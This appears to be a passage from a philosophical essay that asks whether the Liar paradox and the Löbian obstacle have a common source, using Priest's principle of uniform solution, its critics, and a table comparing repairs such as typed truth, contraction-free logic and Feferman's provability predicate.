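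Priest's principle of uniform solution is "same kind of paradox, same kind of solution". Colyvan gives an example that makes it hard to reject outright. One paradox shows that a single grain of sand is a heap, because removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Another shows that a man with a full head of hair is bald, because adding one hair to a bald man's head always leaves him bald. It would be absurd to solve one with infinitely many truth values and the other with a completely different logic.

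Priest's solution to the inclosure paradoxes is *dialetheism*, the view that some contradictions are true. He holds that the Liar sentence is both true and not true, and he weakens the logic so that this contradiction does not imply every other sentence.

Priest later extended the schema, and with it the solution, to the paradox of the heap. Imagine a row of colour patches that runs from red to blue in steps too small to notice. Let Ω be the set of red patches and, for any set X of red patches, let δ(X) be the first patch in the row that is not in X. δ(X) is outside X by definition. It is also red, because it is either the first patch in the row, which is red, or next to a red patch and too similar to it to be another colour. When X is Ω, δ(X) is therefore both red and not red.

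The schema therefore groups the Liar with the heap paradox, which involves no self-reference, and separates the Liar from Curry's paradox, whose reasoning is much closer to Löb's. So even someone who accepts both the schema and the principle has no reason yet to expect the Liar and the Löbian obstacle to have the same solution.

### Smith's objection

In 2000 the philosopher Nicholas Smith objected that the principle holds only relative to a level of abstraction. All paradoxes are of one kind if we describe them only as arguments from plausible premises to an implausible conclusion. But no two are of the same kind when described in full detail, not even the Liar in English and the Liar in arithmetic. Whether the Liar and the Löbian obstacle are of the same kind therefore depends on how much detail we include.

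According to the abstract of *On the Principle of Uniform Solution* (2000), Priest replied that Smith wrongly treats all levels as equal. Priest holds that the appropriate level is that of the relevant cause, which for paradoxes of self-reference is the inclosure schema. He seems right that the cause sets the appropriate level, just as a doctor classifies fevers by the infection that causes them and not by the patient's temperature. But the doctor must first identify the infection, and we must likewise know the cause of two paradoxes before we can use the principle to decide whether to treat them alike.

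Valor Abad (2008), in *The inclosure scheme and the solution to the paradoxes of self-reference*, disputes the second half. Some arguments fit the schema without being paradoxical, so a fault shared by every argument that fits could not explain why only some of them are paradoxes. To explain that, we also have to look at what each argument is about.

Eldridge-Smith (2015) compares paradoxes at a more detailed level, counting them as different in kind if different sets of rules produce them. One of his examples asks whether the phrase "does not satisfy itself" satisfies itself. The other is a predicate that applies to a thing if and only if the thing does not satisfy that predicate. The first leads to a contradiction only when applied to itself, while the second does so when applied to anything. Although they sound alike, Eldridge-Smith traces them to different rules, and each has a counterpart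 in set theory with the same fault.

At this level, Montague's theorem is close to the Liar. Löb's theorem is further from it because its proof also needs the other two derivability conditions.

The standard for what counts as the same solution can also vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, for paradoxes of its general form, it may be enough to show that each operation ⊙ fails one of the two conditions, even if different operations fail different ones. The usual treatments of the Liar and Löb's theorem do not meet even this looser standard. Tarski leaves negation as it is and removes the sentence that would be equivalent to its own negation. In Löb's case, the sentence ψ remains, and for an unproved φ the second condition fails because T cannot prove □φ → φ.

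### The repairs compared

The repair test avoids some of these disputes because we can check what each repair does without first agreeing on a classification. In the table, "stands" means that the theorem still holds after the repair.

| Repair | Liar and Tarski's theorem | Löb's theorem | ω-inconsistency or endless deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed truth | Liar blocked; Tarski's theorem stands | Stands at every level | Avoided if there is a lowest level |
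| No step from "assertible" to "so" | Liar blocked for assertibility; Tarski's theorem stands | Stands, but agents can use finished proofs | Returns with an endless line of acting successors |
| No contraction | Liar blocked; truth schema can be consistent | Proof stops in some logics; not known for a useful arithmetic | Łukasiewicz's version is ω-inconsistent |
| Non-standard definition of proof | Tarski's theorem stands | Fails for the new predicate | Does not arise, as the axioms are unchanged |
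| Weak arithmetic | Tarski's theorem stands | Fails for tableau proofs | Does not arise, as the axioms are true |
| Descending schemas | Tarski's theorem stands | Stands, but each theory can trust the next | Unavoidable for full trust, avoidable for some limited trust |
| The κ parameter | Tarski's theorem stands | Stands, but agents can trust for κ steps | Avoided by changing the goal |
| Probability | Liar-like sentences get middling values; truth stays undefinable | Proof fails for high probability, but a relative returns for certainty | Returns with the reflection principle |

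Typed truth uses Tarski's levels to restrict the word "true", which stops the Liar but leaves Löb's theorem intact. Feferman's non-standard definition of proof changes the word "provable", and it escapes Löb's theorem without affecting Tarski's. This is weaker evidence for separate sources than it seems, because it was partly to be expected when each repair changes only one of the two words.

A fairer comparison makes the same change to both predicates. Feferman's predicate lacks provable provability, so suppose a truth predicate also lacked the corresponding principle, that if φ is true, then it is true that φ is true. Montague's argument doesn't use that principle, so it would still produce a contradiction from necessitation and "if φ is true, then φ". Dropping the principle can therefore remove Löb's theorem but not the paradox.

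In the other direction, one can block the Liar by giving up "if φ is true, then φ" for some sentences. But T does not prove the corresponding principle for provability, "if T proves φ, then φ", for any sentence φ that it does not prove, and this is the obstacle A1 faces.

Still, two results can fail the repair test and have something in common. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Geach pointed out that an unusual kind of negation is not enough to deal with Curry's paradox. Some logics allow a sentence to be equivalent to its own negation, yet still derive everything from Curry sentences. The natural conclusion is that both paradoxes depend on a diagonal sentence and the truth schema, but only the Liar also depends on negation. Likewise, the rows about proof identify something that only Löb's theorem needs, but leave open how much that theorem shares with Tarski's.

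The last column does not vary with either of the others, since ω-inconsistency appears after repairs to truth, proof and probability alike. Weak arithmetic and non-standard proof avoid it, but they don't give agents the general trust that A1 wanted.

Dropping contraction is the only listed repair that stops both derivations at the same step, so among the repairs it is the best evidence for a common source. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways to drop it. In strongly contraction-free approaches, it matters how many times one uses an assumption, as with the coins in the coffee machine. In weakly contraction-free approaches, φ can follow from "γ is true" without establishing the conditional "if γ is true, then φ". Some defend this by making a conditional depend partly on what happens in logically impossible worlds. That may suit talk about truth, but it is hard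 to see why it should apply to whether a number codes a proof.

Smith's objection therefore applies to repairs as well as paradoxes. "Drop contraction" describes a single repair that stops both derivations, but it becomes two repairs once we specify where contraction fails. Dropping it for sentences about truth stops the Liar, and dropping it for statements that something has a proof stops Löb's argument. Łukasiewicz's logic with arithmetic makes only the first change. Priest's reply to Smith would require a common cause that justifies both changes, and the reasons for treating the Liar as half true do not carry over to statements about proofs.
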